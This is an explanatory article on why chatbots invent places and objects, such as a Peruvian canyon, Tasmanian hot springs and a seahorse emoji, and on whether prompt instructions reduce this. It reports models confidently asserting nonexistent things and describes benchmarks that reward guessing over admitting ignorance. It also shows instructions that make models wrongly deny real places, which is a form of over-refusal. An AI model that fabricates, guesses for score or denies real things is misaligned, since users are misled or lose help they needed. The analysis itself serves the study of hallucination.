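# Hallucinated destinations: why chatbots invent places and objects when the true answer is "no", and whether prompt instructions help

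## Places that chatbots invented, and how such errors are counted

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. A hallucinated destination is a place or object that someone wants to find or reach, and that a model wrongly says exists or is there. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce likely continuations of their input. That input, called the prompt, consists of the user's words and any standing instructions from the developer. A prompt is easy to change, so an obvious remedy for invented places is to add a line such as "say so if the place does not exist". An addition like this, made without changing the model, is called a prompt intervention. Whether it helps depends partly on which wrong answers are counted.

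Many travellers now ask chatbots where to go. A 2025 survey by the travel-security company Global Rescue found that 24% of tourists used AI to plan trips, according to Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations*. The tourism researcher Anne Hardy told CNN the figure was about 37% (Ralphs 2026, *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*).

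### A canyon in Peru and a hot spring in Tasmania

The best-known case in a 2025 BBC article on the risks of planning trips with AI came from Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a guide who runs a trekking company in Peru. He met two tourists who were excited to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in the Andes, but no such canyon exists. ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster* reports that the pair showed him a screenshot, "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives", and that he recognised the name as a combination of two places unrelated to the description. They had already spent nearly $160 to reach a rural road with no guide and nowhere to go. Saueurs writes in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that he stopped them from continuing. Gongora Meza worried that people who follow such advice can end up at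 4,000 metres, short of oxygen and without a phone signal.

The evidence for this story is thin. The blogger fialka, in *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*, wrote to the BBC's journalist, who confirmed that the account came from Gongora Meza's first-hand experience and that he had supplied no further proof. fialka also points out that a man who sells guided treks has something to gain from the story. It is also unclear which chatbot the tourists used. Dunne, in *Getting AI bots to plan your next trip could be dangerous*, calls it unspecified, whereas Which?'s *AI can help plan a cheaper holiday* names ChatGPT and describes the pair as hiking into the mountains. Gongora Meza did mention ChatGPT to the BBC, but apparently as an example of the kind of program he meant. The most important gap is the tourists' prompt, which nobody has published. They may have asked for ideas and received an invented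 canyon, or they may have typed in a garbled name and received a description to match.

The Tasmanian case is better documented. In July 2025 the website of Tasmania Tours carried an article titled "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026". The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI* reports that one of the seven was "Weldborough Hot Springs", described as a "peaceful escape" with "therapeutic minerals" and illustrated with AI-generated images. Weldborough is a former tin-mining town with a hotel and a very cold river, but no hot springs. It has 33 permanent residents, according to the census figure in The New Daily's *Tourists flock to Tasmanian hot springs, only to find an AI hallucination* (2026).

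Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel, began to get puzzling phone calls in September. She told CNN that they rose to about five a day, and that two or three people a day arrived in person. Saueurs reports that one group of 24 drivers from the mainland had taken a detour to bathe there. Visitors seem to have lost mainly time, but the tour company fared worse. It told CNN, in Ralphs's report, that the online hate and the damage to its reputation had been "absolutely soul-destroying".

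These visitors had read about the springs on a web page, and none is on record as having heard of them from a chatbot. The company's owner, Scott Hennessey, said that an outside marketing firm had used AI to produce the posts, and that this one went up while he was abroad and had not reviewed it. The entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1409* (2026), lists the AI system as unknown. The prompt is also unknown, as in the Peruvian case. Only the marketing firm was in a position to give the AI careful instructions, so nothing a tourist typed could have prevented the error.

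### Three ways to ask about something that is not there

A negative query is a question or request whose true answer is "no", "none" or "it does not exist". It comes in three forms, all of which can be illustrated with the springs at Weldborough.

"Is there a hot spring in Weldborough?" is an existence question, which can be answered yes or no, and the correct answer is no. "How do I get to the hot spring in Weldborough?" is a presupposing question because it assumes the spring exists. A correct answer has to reject that premise instead of giving directions. "Recommend a hot spring in Weldborough" is an open request, which is a negative query only when nothing fits it. "Recommend a hot spring in Tasmania" is not a negative query, because the island has real thermal springs at Hastings, which appeared in the same article as the invented ones.

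A request for a fixed number of things may be only partly answerable. If someone asks for seven hot springs in a region that has three, at most three places on the list can be correct. The title of the Tasmanian article suggests a request of this kind, but that is a guess without the prompt.

The definition depends on the true answer, not on whether the question contains negative words. "Isn't there a hot spring at Hastings?" contains a negative word, but its true answer is yes. "Which Tasmanian towns have no hot spring?" also contains one, but its true answer is a long list of towns, including Weldborough. A model could have trouble with words like "not" and "no" without having trouble with absent things, or the reverse.

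The wording of a question affects how often chatbots treat a made-up thing as real. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 made-up terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and threw out any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When asked whether the thing existed, six widely used models answered as if it did 16.2% of the time. When asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists, they did so 33.4% of the time. On a smaller set of made-up terms, the rate for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from about 6% to about 42%. Most of these items were technical terms and events, and few were places, so the size of the gap may not carry over to hot springs.

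Queries can also presuppose a claim more or less strongly. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote queries about claims in health, science and general knowledge at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. For Weldborough, the strongest query would be something like "Write an article on the health benefits of the Weldborough hot springs, with references". Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged across all five strengths, and 37% to 70% at the strongest. A marketing firm's request for copy is closer to the strongest query than a tourist's question about whether a place is real.

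### False positives and false negatives

A fair count of these errors has to include questions about real things, because a model that answered "no such place" to everything would never invent a hot spring but would be useless. Each answer then falls into one of four categories: the model correctly confirms that a real thing exists, wrongly denies it, correctly says that a nonexistent thing doesn't exist, or wrongly claims that it does.

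| | The answer treats the thing as real | The answer denies the thing, or declines |
|---|---|---|
| The thing does not exist (negative query) | False positive | Correct |
| The thing exists (positive query) | Correct | False negative |

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of negative queries. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of positive queries. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither changes when the proportion of negative queries changes.

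*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about places, calls false positives "entity fabrication" and false negatives "entity omission". The options in one of its multiple-choice questions include "Silver Spoon Cafe", a fabricated name, Haidian Library, which is in Beijing's Haidian District, and "None of the other options". A model that picks the cafe commits entity fabrication, while one that picks "None of the other options" commits entity omission because it overlooks the library.

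The two rates leave out some errors. ZME Science reports that ChatGPT told a traveller in Japan that the last ropeway down from Mount Misen left at 17:30, but it had already closed, and she was stuck at the top. The mountain and the ropeway are real, so that answer would count as correct in the table.

Classifying an answer can also be harder than it looks in the table. Jung and Gonen count an answer as a hallucination unless it abstains, either by declining to answer or by admitting ignorance. They read 64 abstaining answers by hand and found that 17% contained an invented or incorrect fact about something else. For example, a chatbot might say that the springs at Weldborough don't exist, then recommend other nonexistent springs nearby.

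Counting only hallucinations can also make models look more accurate than they are. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave models a written brief on a city area and then asked questions with a false premise, for example that there were supermarkets nearby. For Chicago, hallucination rates were between 0% and 2.1% in the models that resisted the premise and between 9% and 16% in those that accepted it. For Hanoi, almost every model accepted the premise, yet the hallucination rate stayed near zero because the models misread the brief instead of adding information from outside it.

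### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone tests a chatbot on 100 negative queries about places that do not exist and 100 positive queries about places that do. With no special instruction, the chatbot produces 40 false positives and 5 false negatives. The tester then adds a line telling the chatbot to say so when it cannot confirm that a place exists. With that line, it produces 15 false positives and 20 false negatives.

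The false positive rate has fallen from 40% to 15%, but the false negative rate has risen from 5% to 20%. Total errors on the 200 queries have fallen from 45 to 35, which looks like a modest success. On a test with only non-existent places, errors would have fallen by well over half.

Users, however, do not ask about real and nonexistent places equally often. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 user queries are negative and that the error rates are the same as above. Without the instruction, the 100 negative queries produce 40 errors and the 900 positive ones produce 45, for a total of 85. With the instruction, errors on negative queries fall to 15, but errors on positive queries rise to 180 (20% of 900), so the total more than doubles to 195.

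| Share of queries that are negative | Errors per 1,000 before | Errors per 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 150 |
| 50% | 225 | 175 |
| 37.5% | 181 | 181 |
| 20% | 120 | 190 |
| 10% | 85 | 195 |

If *p* is the share of negative queries, the instruction removes 0.25*p* errors per query and adds 0.15(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%, so the instruction lowers total errors only when the share of negative queries is higher than that.

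Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations and found a false presupposition in about 13% of them. The share was 21% and 25% in earlier collections of naturally occurring questions. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is wide, and the count includes only questions with false presuppositions, so the share of negative queries of all three forms could be higher. The researchers expect more false presuppositions in medicine and law, where lay people know less. Travellers may know similarly little about the remote valleys they ask about. Still, all three figures are well below 37.5%.

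The trade-off in the invented example also appears in real data. Wang and colleagues instructed Gemini 3 Flash to check questions about cancer for errors first and reject any question that had one. They used the same model to grade the answers from 1 to 5. On questions with a false presupposition, the instruction reduced the share of answers given one of the two lowest grades from 70% to 46%. On sound questions, where a low grade meant that the model had wrongly disputed the question, that share rose from 0% to 27%. If 13% of questions have a false presupposition, about 9% of answers would get a low grade without the instruction and 29% with it. Across their four question sets, plain answering had the best overall score when they weighted the results by the 13% figure.

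Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which is often wrong. A hiker who goes looking for an invented canyon at 4,000 metres could die, while a tourist who is told that a real thermal pool doesn't exist only misses a visit. If a false positive is *c* times as bad as a false negative, then in the 10% case the instruction prevents 25 false positives and adds 135 false negatives, so it does more good than harm once *c* exceeds 5.4. For a hiker in the Andes, *c* seems likely to be well above that. But for someone who needs the nearest clinic, a false "there isn't one" might be the more dangerous error, and then even a large drop in inventions would not justify the extra denials.

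False negatives are also much less visible. The 24 drivers at Weldborough knew something had gone wrong as soon as they reached the hotel. Someone whose chatbot wrongly answers that a real hot spring does not exist stays at home and has nothing to report, so news stories and incident databases probably undercount these errors.

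## Why a model describes a place it has no knowledge of

Without the prompt, nobody can find out why a chatbot described the Sacred Canyon of Humantay, but researchers have explanations for why language models produce such descriptions in general. The best developed is a mathematical account of training. Experiments on the activity inside models and comparisons of differently worded questions add to it but leave more unexplained.

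### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a "base model" learns to imitate the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into a chatbot, partly by rewarding good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining creates hallucinations, and that many survive post-training because of how the field grades models.

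Their argument about pretraining links producing true statements to judging whether a given statement is true. A model that produces statements can also be used to judge them, by marking a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. If this method often misjudges statements, the model must also produce false ones.

To make this exact, take a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. Let *V* be the number of plausible true statements and *F* the number of plausible false ones, and mark a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/*F*. If *m* is the share of the test that this method misjudges, and *g* is the share of false statements in what the model generates, then

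*g* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*F* − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text.

Misjudged false statements each have a probability above the threshold of 1/*F*, so the model generates them at least as often as their share of all false statements. Misjudged true statements fall below the threshold. If they make up 30% of the training text, about 30% of a well-calibrated model's output must also fall below the threshold. True statements below the threshold can make up at most *V*/*F* of the output, because there are only *V* true statements and each of these has a probability of at most 1/*F*. The rest of that 30% must be false statements. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

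Suppose 10 of a country's 1,010 towns have a hot spring, and consider statements of the form "There is a hot spring in this town". Then *V* is 10 and *F* is 1,000. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 20% of the test, at least 39% (0.40 − 0.01) of the hot springs it mentions do not exist, even though every sentence it learned from was true.

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains some, now including the Tasmania Tours article, so actual error rates could be higher. The model's calibration matters more than this assumption. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never make a false statement, but it would imitate its training text very badly and *δ* would be large. Kalai and colleagues show that standard pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because whenever it is not zero, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the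 model's fit. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies to base models, and they explicitly reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable in all language models.

The bound also guarantees nothing for existence questions such as "Is there a hot spring in Weldborough?", because they have only one wrong answer, which makes *V*/*F* at least 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with a fixed set of options and exactly one right answer. With two options, a model's error rate is at least as high as the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of the same type could achieve.

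### Facts that appear only once

True and false statements are hardest to tell apart when no pattern separates them, which is the case for birthdays but not for spelling. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The district that a small village belongs to is a similar fact, at least when the village's name gives no clue.

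For such arbitrary facts, the paper relates the error rate to the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose question comes up exactly once with an answer. This builds on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of a sample made up of things seen only once to estimate the chance that the next thing will be new. If a fifth of the sentences about villages concern a village that no other sentence mentions, then about a fifth of future questions will concern villages that the training text never mentioned. A calibrated base model answers these questions about as readily as the others, even though it can only guess.

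With *s* for the singleton rate, *N* for the number of training examples and *F* now for the number of wrong answers to each question, the theorem states that, with at least 99% probability,

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/*F* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

A hypothetical country has 400 districts, and a training text has 100 million sentences that each give a village's district. If 20 million of them are the only sentence about their village, *s* is 20%. The two correction terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%, so a calibrated base model gets at least 18% of questions about a village's district wrong. With the same singleton rate but only a million sentences, this guaranteed minimum drops below 8%, and with 100,000 it disappears.

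These villages are all real. The theorem assumes that each question has a correct answer other than "I don't know", but "How do I get to the Sacred Canyon of Humantay?" has none. The theorem therefore explains why models get obscure real places wrong, but it would have to be extended to explain invented ones. The more general bound covers some inventions, because a sentence about "Weldborough Hot Springs" is a plausible false statement like any other. But it applies only to the overall error rate and cannot predict which springs a model will make up.

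### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. For example, a random guess at which of 400 districts a village is in earns an average of 1/400 of a point. The same holds for a model that can search the web, whenever the search turns up nothing useful.

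The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer that contained a hallucination. The researchers propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, also complained that wrong answers go unpenalised when it launched its own test.

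The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but its importance depends on how closely developers tune their models to these benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues counted benchmarks but did not compare two otherwise identical models trained under different grading rules, which would be much stronger evidence. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, so they may well have seen the pressure firsthand, but they do not document it in the paper.

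### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The statistical argument doesn't explain why a chatbot declines to discuss one unfamiliar name and confidently describes another. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the difference inside Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small Google models. They took basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, a public database, and checked what the models could recall about each. They classified a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and left out the rest.

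They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many components, few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them distinguished known from unknown names in all four types, including cities. To check this, the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models were trained, and the "unknown" components were more active on these.

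Changing the components also changed the answers. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the model declined to answer almost all of them. When they removed that component's influence, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

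The cities came from a database of real things, so an "unknown" city was a real one that the model could recall nothing about. A model whose only signal was whether it could recall anything about a place could not tell an obscure real village from an invented one. If it declined to discuss both, it would produce fewer false positives but more false negatives.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in the company's chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, because a circuit that makes it say it lacks information is active unless something suppresses it. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the circuit and allow an answer. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers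 activated the "known answer" features directly, the model fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

Anthropic found that this suppression can wrongly occur when a model recognises a person's name but has no other information about them. Recognising the name turns off the default refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer. The experiments support this account for a few short prompts about people, but the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and Anthropic warns that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Both this study and the one by Ferrando and colleagues used models that are now well over a year old.

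A plausible name that combines real place names might cause the same failure. According to Gongora Meza, the name of the canyon in Peru combined the names of two real places. If the familiar parts were enough to activate the "known entity" features, they would switch off the refusal and the model would invent a description. This is an inference, because neither study tested compound place names.

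There is also some evidence against the idea that familiar parts make an invented name register as known. Ferrando and colleagues give "20 Angry Men" and "The Beatles song 'Turquoise Submarine'" as examples of text that activated the "unknown" component in Gemma 2 2B, although each title is one word away from a famous one. But these are only a few illustrations from one model, and famous titles may be a special case. Training text repeats "Yellow Submarine" in the same form many thousands of times, whereas travel writing refers to valleys and canyons in many ways, so an odd place name may stand out less. Jung and Gonen's made-up terms also combined parts of real ones, and models accepted only a minority of them, which fits a signal that usually works but sometimes fails. Comparing the two components' activity on real places, compounds and nonsense names would show whether familiar parts have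 this effect in a given model.

Open requests may avoid this safeguard. "Recommend a hot spring in Tasmania" contains no unfamiliar name, so nothing in the question would prompt the model to decline. An invented spring would first appear after the model has started producing a list. No experiment here tested this either, but it would explain how an article about seven hot springs could include one that does not exist.

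### Questions that take the place for granted

The wording of a question can also make a model more likely to describe a place that doesn't exist. People who ask for directions to a hot spring are usually asking about a real one, and the replies usually contain directions. A model trained to imitate such exchanges would be expected to give directions to the invented hot spring in Weldborough too. The best evidence for this comes from Jung and Gonen, who found that models treated made-up terms as real about twice as often when the question presupposed that they existed.

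A much larger study found almost no effect. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) took 369,837 queries from 13 public question sets and used a language model to label 17 features of their wording and content, including whether each query contained a presupposition. They rephrased each query six times and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer every version. They called a query "safe" if no answer counted as a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did.

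A presupposition multiplied the odds of a query falling into a worse category by only 1.058. If a query otherwise had a 20% chance of not being safe, a presupposition would raise that to about 21%. Vague questions had the largest increase, with an odds ratio of 2.382, which would raise the same 20% to about 37%. Presuppositions were also common among the safe queries.

The two results are compatible if only false presuppositions cause problems. "When was the Eiffel Tower finished?" presupposes that the tower exists, which is harmless because it does. Watson and colleagues' label appears to cover both true and false presuppositions, and quiz and exam questions are mostly about real things. Their result is good evidence that presupposing something isn't a problem in itself, but it provides little evidence about how a model responds when asked for directions to a spring that doesn't exist.

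Their finding on answerability may be more relevant, because a question that assumes an invented place exists has no clear, retrievable answer. Queries that did have such an answer had an odds ratio of 0.331, which would reduce a 20% risk to about 8%. But the study is correlational, and answerable queries differed from the others in so many ways that the researchers decline to treat answerability as a cause. All the answers came from a single model, released in 2024.

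Queries with negation had an odds ratio of 1.364, which would turn a 20% risk into about 25%. But a model that handles "not" better might still give directions to an invented spring, because a request for directions needs no negative word. If models have a general habit of saying yes, it would matter mainly for questions about whether something exists.

### How often current models guess

If grading encourages guessing, models from developers with different priorities should guess at different rates, and they do. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, which penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

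incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half the cases where it failed to give the correct one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

The figure is not a false positive rate, which concerns things that do not exist, because the questions ask for facts that have a correct answer, in subjects such as law, health, business and software. A model that readily admits it doesn't know an obscure legal fact might still give directions to a canyon it has invented.

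Two Google models had the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. At the high end, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November, both at the highest reasoning setting. More knowledge does not seem to stop models from guessing, since Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the same test.

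The rate can also change a lot from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test by removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting others, so the 51% is not directly comparable with Astra 6.2's 59%. The company's overall ranking of models now bases 10% of the score on accuracy on this test and 5% on avoiding hallucinations, which is a small step towards the grading that Kalai and colleagues want.

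A lower hallucination rate can come with fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks Carbon first on AA-Omniscience, with a net score of 54. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, as its scale implies, then Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, got about 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more incorrect ones. Its extra correct answers outweigh its extra errors only if a correct answer helps the user nearly twice as much as a wrong one harms them.

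## The seahorse emoji and the supposed habit of saying yes

The seahorse emoji is easier to study than the Peruvian canyon or the Tasmanian hot spring, because anyone can ask a chatbot "Is there a seahorse emoji?" and check the answer. The Unicode Consortium, which sets the standard for digital characters, publishes the full list of emojis, and it doesn't include a seahorse.

There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 several leading chatbots said there was one and then failed to produce it. The earliest known screenshot dates from October 2024, according to Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*, but the question became famous only in September 2025. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* reports that ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, offered a string of sea creatures, a horse, a unicorn and a dragon. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 tried a unicorn and a wave, apologised for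 not displaying emojis reliably, and still insisted that "there is definitely a seahorse emoji". Google's AI Mode correctly said no, and heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI did too.

These are single conversations, and good figures on how often each model says yes are hard to find. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, an online test that began that September, collected ten answers from each of six models and used a language model to judge them. It combined the judgements into a "delusion score", which averaged 126.83 but is hard to interpret. One question for the judge was whether the answer suggested "that a seahorse does in fact exist", which could refer to the animal rather than the emoji. A later release added the word "emoji".

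The sample answers are more useful than the scores. In one, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b answered yes and gave a table with the emoji's code point (its number in the Unicode standard), its year of release and its appearance on five platforms. The code point, U+1F99B, belongs to the hippopotamus emoji. In another, the same model repeated the dolphin emoji over and over without reaching an answer. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, produced a unicorn, a horse and an octopus, wrote that there was no seahorse emoji, and then invented one that it dated to a 2023 update. Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smallest models in the test, correctly answered in SeahorseBench that there was none.

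### Why the model can't print it

The best-known analysis, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) by AI researcher Theia Vogel, uses a technique called the logit lens. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. After the last layer, an output step compares these numbers with those for every token in the model's vocabulary and gives each token a score.

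The logit lens applies this output step after earlier layers too. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, from Oliver's Notes, explains that this shows which tokens the model would rate most likely if it had to produce its output at that point. The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post about GPT-2.

*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Vogel found something like "seahorse + emoji" in the late layers. This is a sensible computation, because a model normally produces an emoji by combining the idea of the thing with the idea of an emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reprints a similar explanation by Brian Huang. The combination works for a horse or a fish because a matching output exists, but there is no matching output for a seahorse.

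As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the model used only three numbers, standing for sea life, horses and emojis, and its internal signal for the seahorse emoji was (1, 1, 1). For each token, the output step multiplies the signal's numbers by the token's matching numbers and adds up the results.

| Token | Sea life | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji (does not exist) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
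| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Car emoji | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If there were a seahorse emoji, it would have the highest score. Without it, the fish and the horse tie for the highest score, and in a real model small differences would decide between them. The output step has no minimum score, so the model always produces something. Real models use thousands of numbers and often build an emoji from several tokens, but the example fits the fish, horses and unicorns in their actual answers.

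Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the logit lens useful but "often brittle", and found that a separately trained readout for each layer was more reliable. That brittleness is probably less of a problem for Vogel's finding, which concerns late layers, than for one about early layers, because the late layers are closest to the form the output step expects.

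The loop begins when the first wrong emoji becomes part of the text the model has to continue. That text now contains a claim that there is a seahorse emoji, followed by a fish, so a correction is likely to come next. But the correction also needs a seahorse emoji, so the model fails again. Spicker adds that the growing list of wrong emojis pushes the model towards different ones, until it repeats itself or gives up. Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen, a blogger whose theory Know Your Meme summarises, points out that statements followed by corrections are very common in training text.

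Spicker argues that this isn't an ordinary hallucination, because the model's knowledge is correct and only its vocabulary is lacking, so more factual training would not help. That reasonably describes the loop but not the answer that starts it. "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji" is an ordinary false statement, and the model outputs it before trying to print the emoji. A model that has learned the fact can answer no, as Gemini did. The false claim can also occur without the loop, as in gpt-oss-20b's confident table about the hippopotamus's code point.

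### Why the model says it exists

duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations Vogel suggested for the false claim. The first is that many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji and have said so online, and that models learned from what they wrote. Such a shared false memory is called the Mandela effect, after the many people who wrongly remembered Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text, but here the training text probably contained the error.

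The second explanation is generalisation. So many other sea animals have emojis that a seahorse seems likely to have one too. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

Asking about absent emojis that few people misremember would be the best way to separate the two explanations. If false memories are the cause, models should say yes mostly to emojis that people online claim to have seen. If generalisation is the cause, they should say yes whenever enough similar things have emojis. Know Your Meme mentions a Reddit screenshot from September 2025 in which "Is there a dragonfly emoji?" caused a similar breakdown in ChatGPT. Several other insects have emojis, but the dragonfly does not, and there is no well-known false memory of one. That favours generalisation, but it is only one screenshot. The two explanations may also overlap, since people could have formed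 the false memory by making the same generalisation.

For travel, generalisation is the more worrying possibility. Few people share a false memory of a particular canyon in Peru, but a model could invent any number of plausible canyons by generalising.

### What newer models' answers can show

The seahorse question has become a poor test of newer models because it is so famous. Gemini and Meta AI already had information about the online discussion when heise asked them in 2025. A model with that information can answer correctly about seahorses without being any better at recognising when other emojis don't exist.

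Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of the leading models of late 2026. The company Opper runs an "AI Roundtable" in which several models vote on a question. In one round on whether a seahorse emoji exists, GPT-5 answered yes and gave the code point U+1F99F, which is the mosquito emoji. OpenAI's older o3 answered no and listed several sea creatures that do have emojis.

In another round, Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that there was no dedicated seahorse emoji but still voted to "present" one. Claude described the wording of the other choice, "This is not an option", as unhelpful, so the vote reflects the available choices more than the model's knowledge.

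### Do models simply prefer "yes"?

Tangermann gives the popular explanation that ChatGPT answers this way because it is eager to please the user, but it isn't obvious why "yes" would please someone who has asked a neutral question. A simpler explanation is that models tend to say yes to anything. People show a similar tendency in surveys, called acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that puts its size at around 10%.

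Braun tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on nine tasks based on legal documents, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question came in five versions. The neutral version offered two options, as in "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'." The other four asked for a yes or no: is the clause valid, do you agree that it is, don't you agree that it is, and do you disagree that it is? A model with a human-like bias toward saying yes should choose "valid" more often when yes means "valid".

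In English the opposite happened. GPT-4o chose the second option, such as "void", 37% of the time in the neutral version but answered "no" 63% of the time in the plain yes-or-no version. The other four models also shifted towards "no". German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, for example, the number of "no" answers rose by 220% for Mistral's model but fell by 24% for GPT-4o.

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement. The results for the "disagree" version make this doubtful. GPT-4o chose the first option, "valid", 63% of the time in the neutral version, so if it were consistent, it would have said "no" 63% of the time when asked whether it disagreed with that option. It said "no" only 43% of the time, and all the other models also said "no" less often than consistency would require. The models may instead have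 picked "valid" too often in the neutral version because it was listed first, which would fit both results. Either way, the plain English questions provide no evidence of a preference for "yes".

An older study also found too many denials. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, gave three models a passage of text and a statement about it. They turned each of 2,290 yes-or-no questions into a true statement and a false one. For example, ChatGPT rejected both the statement that the answer to a question about quartz was "yes" and the statement that it was "no".

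| Model | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

These percentages exclude answers the researchers could not classify as true or false. All three models date from 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it does show that excessive agreement was not universal even then.

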